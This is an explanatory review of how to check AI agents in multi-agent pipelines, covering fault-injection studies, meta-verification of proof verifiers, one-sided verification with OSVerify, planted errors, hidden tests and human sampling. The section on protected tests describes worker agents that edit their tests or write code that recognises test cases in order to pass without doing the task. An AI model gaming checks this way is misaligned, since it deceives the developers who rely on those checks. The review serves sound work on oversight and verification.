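Developers can compare arrangements of agents by deliberately breaking part of each one, a method called fault injection. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by making one worker agent in each produce subtle errors. Average performance fell by 23.7 points in systems where agents pass work down a line, 10.5 points where they talk as equals, and 5.5 points where a senior agent compares or oversees the others' work.

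The team also let agents challenge the messages they received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. These changes recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance in the two systems they improved most. However, the models are old, and the study tested only two systems with each structure. The faulty agent was always a worker, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the inspector fails.

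In the tests by Jia and colleagues, designs that return work for review and revision neutralised more than 40 percent of the faults that caused one-way pipelines to collapse.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between agents. Across 100 tasks and three models, they introduced 15,882 faults, such as lost, late, incomplete or altered messages. In the basic pipeline, the worker's evidence reached the final decision agent only through a verifier, and 3.3 percent of the damaged runs succeeded. A second version also sent the evidence directly to the decision agent, and 53.0 percent succeeded. A version with a supervisor did no better than the basic pipeline, at 3.2 percent, because it also had only one path for the evidence.

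The second path helped only if the fault came after the paths divided, because both paths lacked any request or observation lost before then. In a matched comparison, adding the second path recovered 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5 percent.

The team also added a check that rejected bad evidence and fetched it again. How well this worked depended on how far the fault reached, as these counts of successful runs out of 18 show:

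| Where the evidence was corrupted | One path, with the check | Two paths, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and repeat deliveries | 0 | 18 |
| Every path | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a common-cause failure, and no retry could fix it because every copy came through a damaged route.

A second path can also hide a failing auditor. In one set of two-path runs without the check, an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2 percent of runs, but every run still succeeded, so a developer who looked only at the final results would have missed the problem.

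The hardest faults to notice were incomplete messages that still looked valid. In one run, the verifier accepted a message with three required pieces of evidence missing. Of the fully recorded failures caused by incomplete messages, 76.2 percent gave no immediate warning. According to the published findings for *agentchaos sdk*, a fault-injection tool, truncated and empty outputs also spread silently, and a fault that persists throughout a run can cancel the advantage of a better arrangement.

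An agent that stops altogether needs a replacement. In *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026), a small monitoring program watches each agent and replaces it if it times out or repeatedly fails its reviews. When Lee and colleagues randomly terminated agents during a software task, accuracy fell only from 75.3 to 71.1 percent. It fell from 68.1 to 4.5 percent for Huang and colleagues' design with challengers and an inspector, which can correct a bad message but can't recover a terminated agent's work.

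This comparison favours MA-Mesh because it tests the failure that the replacement mechanism is meant to repair. The mechanism also relies on one agent to create all the replacements, and that agent could become a single point of failure.

### Checking the auditor's reasons

A developer can add a second auditor that examines the first one's objections. Shao and colleagues used this method, called meta-verification, to train the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2:

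1. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps or 0 for fatal flaws. The developers trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
2. This training rewarded the right score even if the reasons were wrong. A verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0 while inventing the fault.
3. Mathematicians then scored the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and justified the score. The developers used these ratings to train a meta-verifier.
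4. They trained the verifier again, with a reward that also depended on the meta-verifier's rating.

For a report in the required format, the new reward was

reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's rating

If the verifier correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 but invents the reason, the first part of its reward is 1. A meta-verifier rating of 0 then reduces the whole reward to 0.

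The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so the real gain may be smaller. The method also does little to detect faults the verifier missed, because the meta-verifier reads only the faults that were reported.

Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof to catch faults that a single run might miss. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, they gave the proof that score. If no run produced a confirmed fault, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every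 run missed a fault, the faulty proof would enter the training data as a correct one and could teach the next verifier to make the same mistake.

### One-sided verification

False alarms matter most when sound outputs are rare and valuable. In a search for new mathematical proofs, for example, rejecting the only correct proof could waste the whole search. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the share of valid solutions that an auditor may reject. Within that limit, the auditor should reject as many invalid solutions as possible, and human experts read the rest.

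If *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, *R* is the auditor's recall and *F* is its false-alarm rate, then

solutions an expert reads per valid one = 1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *R*) / (*p* × (1 − *F*))

Suppose that 5 percent of solutions are valid and the auditor wrongly rejects 5 percent of those. The expert then reads 11 solutions for each valid one if the auditor catches 50 percent of the invalid solutions, and 3 if it catches 90 percent.

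In the paper's system, OSVerify, a proposer agent divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in each, with the full solution still available. A validator agent then classifies each proposed error as unreal, minor or substantial. A solution fails if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is substantial.

The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this by giving the same model both jobs on research-level problems and measuring how well it separated bad cases from good ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors.

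With the false-alarm limit at 5 percent, the auditors rejected these shares of invalid solutions, all using the small model gpt-oss-120b:

| Method | University competition | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over repeated judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

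A score of 0 means the method could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold using solutions whose correctness they already knew, so a developer who has to set it in advance may get worse results. The research set also has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5 percent limit allows just one false rejection.

OSVerify has also helped with stronger models. According to Liu, it found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 mathematical preprints released by OpenAI that OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived correction. In another case, it found a serious error in an AI-assisted proof. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the repaired proof. OSVerify's developers selected these cases, so the cases don't show how often it misses errors.

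Its rule that a solution passes when the proposer finds nothing also creates a possible single point of failure. If the proposer crashes and returns an empty list, the result could look the same as a clean review, so the software needs to confirm that the proposer finished its work.

### Planted errors and human samples

A simple way to check that an auditor works is to give it outputs with known errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a small test in which a fake worker cites an invented study, and the test passes only if the system rejects the output. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that developers either alter a correct output from a clean run or replay a failure from an earlier run. It recommends introducing errors at handoffs, because an error gains authority each time another agent passes it on.

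If an auditor misses 6 of 40 planted errors, its estimated miss rate is 15 percent, but the true rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be from 7 to 29 percent, and natural errors may be much harder to catch. Planted errors are more dependable for detecting a breakdown in the auditor than for estimating its miss rate. An auditor that normally misses 20 percent of them has less than a 1 percent chance of missing three in a row, so three straight misses are a good reason to stop and investigate.

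Tests of an auditor should also include outputs known to be sound. Xu and colleagues' panel would probably have rejected a correct proof, which would have exposed its fault. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of how well agents set up research software, takes this precaution with its own checking programs. Its developers prepared a separate correct solution for each of 51 tasks and confirmed that the task's checking program accepted it.

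An auditor can break after a change of model, prompt or software, so testing it once before launch is not enough. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends fault-injection experiments at least once a month. The developer should keep the planted errors away from clients and, given Vaid's results, out of any record that other workers read.

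Planted errors cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. To find others, people need to read a random sample of the work the auditor accepted. Vaid used a similar scheme to check a program that detected cheating. Language models read everything the program flagged and a random 10 percent of the rest. In the first experiment, only 78 percent of the program's flags were right, but after Vaid revised the program, more than 99 percent were. A developer who wanted a check from outside the models would have to use people as readers.

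Small samples give weak assurance. If a person reads 100 accepted reports and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be almost 3 percent. It takes about 300 faultless reports to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. The person must also open the sources, because someone who only skims reports can approve them by habit too.

### Blocking by default and protected tests

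If an auditor fails to return a verdict, blocking the output is the safer choice when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a payment or a published dataset. If the output is a draft that a person will read anyway, the pipeline can pass it on, clearly labeled as unchecked. In both cases, the failure should trigger an alert. Otherwise, a developer may assume that outputs are being blocked because the auditor is strict, or getting through because the worker agent is doing good work.

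A worker that can edit its tests can pass them without doing the task, so the tests should be stored where it has no write access. Even if the tests are read-only, a worker can write code that recognises the test cases. Vaid therefore suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. After the agent finishes, *DeployBench* runs a hidden program that repeats the required experiment.

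Hidden tests give workers less help. According to *BOBA*, telling an agent once which tests failed helps as much as about three rounds of insisting that something is wrong. A developer can get the benefits of both detailed feedback and hidden tests by giving workers full results from one set of tests and keeping another set secret for the final decision.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. Honest agents in Vaid's experiments could report the faulty test because they could see it. Workers can't do this with a hidden test, so the known sound outputs are the main protection against a faulty one.

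### Who checks the last checker?

If every auditor needs another auditor, the chain seems to have no end. One answer is that the task can become easier at each step, as it does from OSVerify's proposer to its validator. But the last auditor can still be wrong, and it may share a false brief or a blind spot with all the others.

The chain of checks has to end with something other than another model's opinion, such as Lean's kernel for a mathematical proof, the published accounts for the retailer report, or the result of running a program. Each of these checks the work against a standard that somebody has to choose, and people can dispute the choice, as Liu notes they have with the Lean statement in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

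*BOBA* argues that only the person who wrote a request can judge whether the result meets it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more broadly that autonomous AI systems need human judgement. It also argues that people need to check the system as a whole, because components that each work as designed can still cause a failure together. The cautious rules of Xu and colleagues' panel caused a failure in much the same way.

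A person at the end of the chain can also make mistakes and has time to read only a small part of the work, so they can't guarantee that every report is right. But people can estimate how often the system fails by comparing a random sample of finished reports with the clients' requests and the original sources. That estimate doesn't depend on any auditor agent's verdict, so it remains useful even if every auditor has failed.
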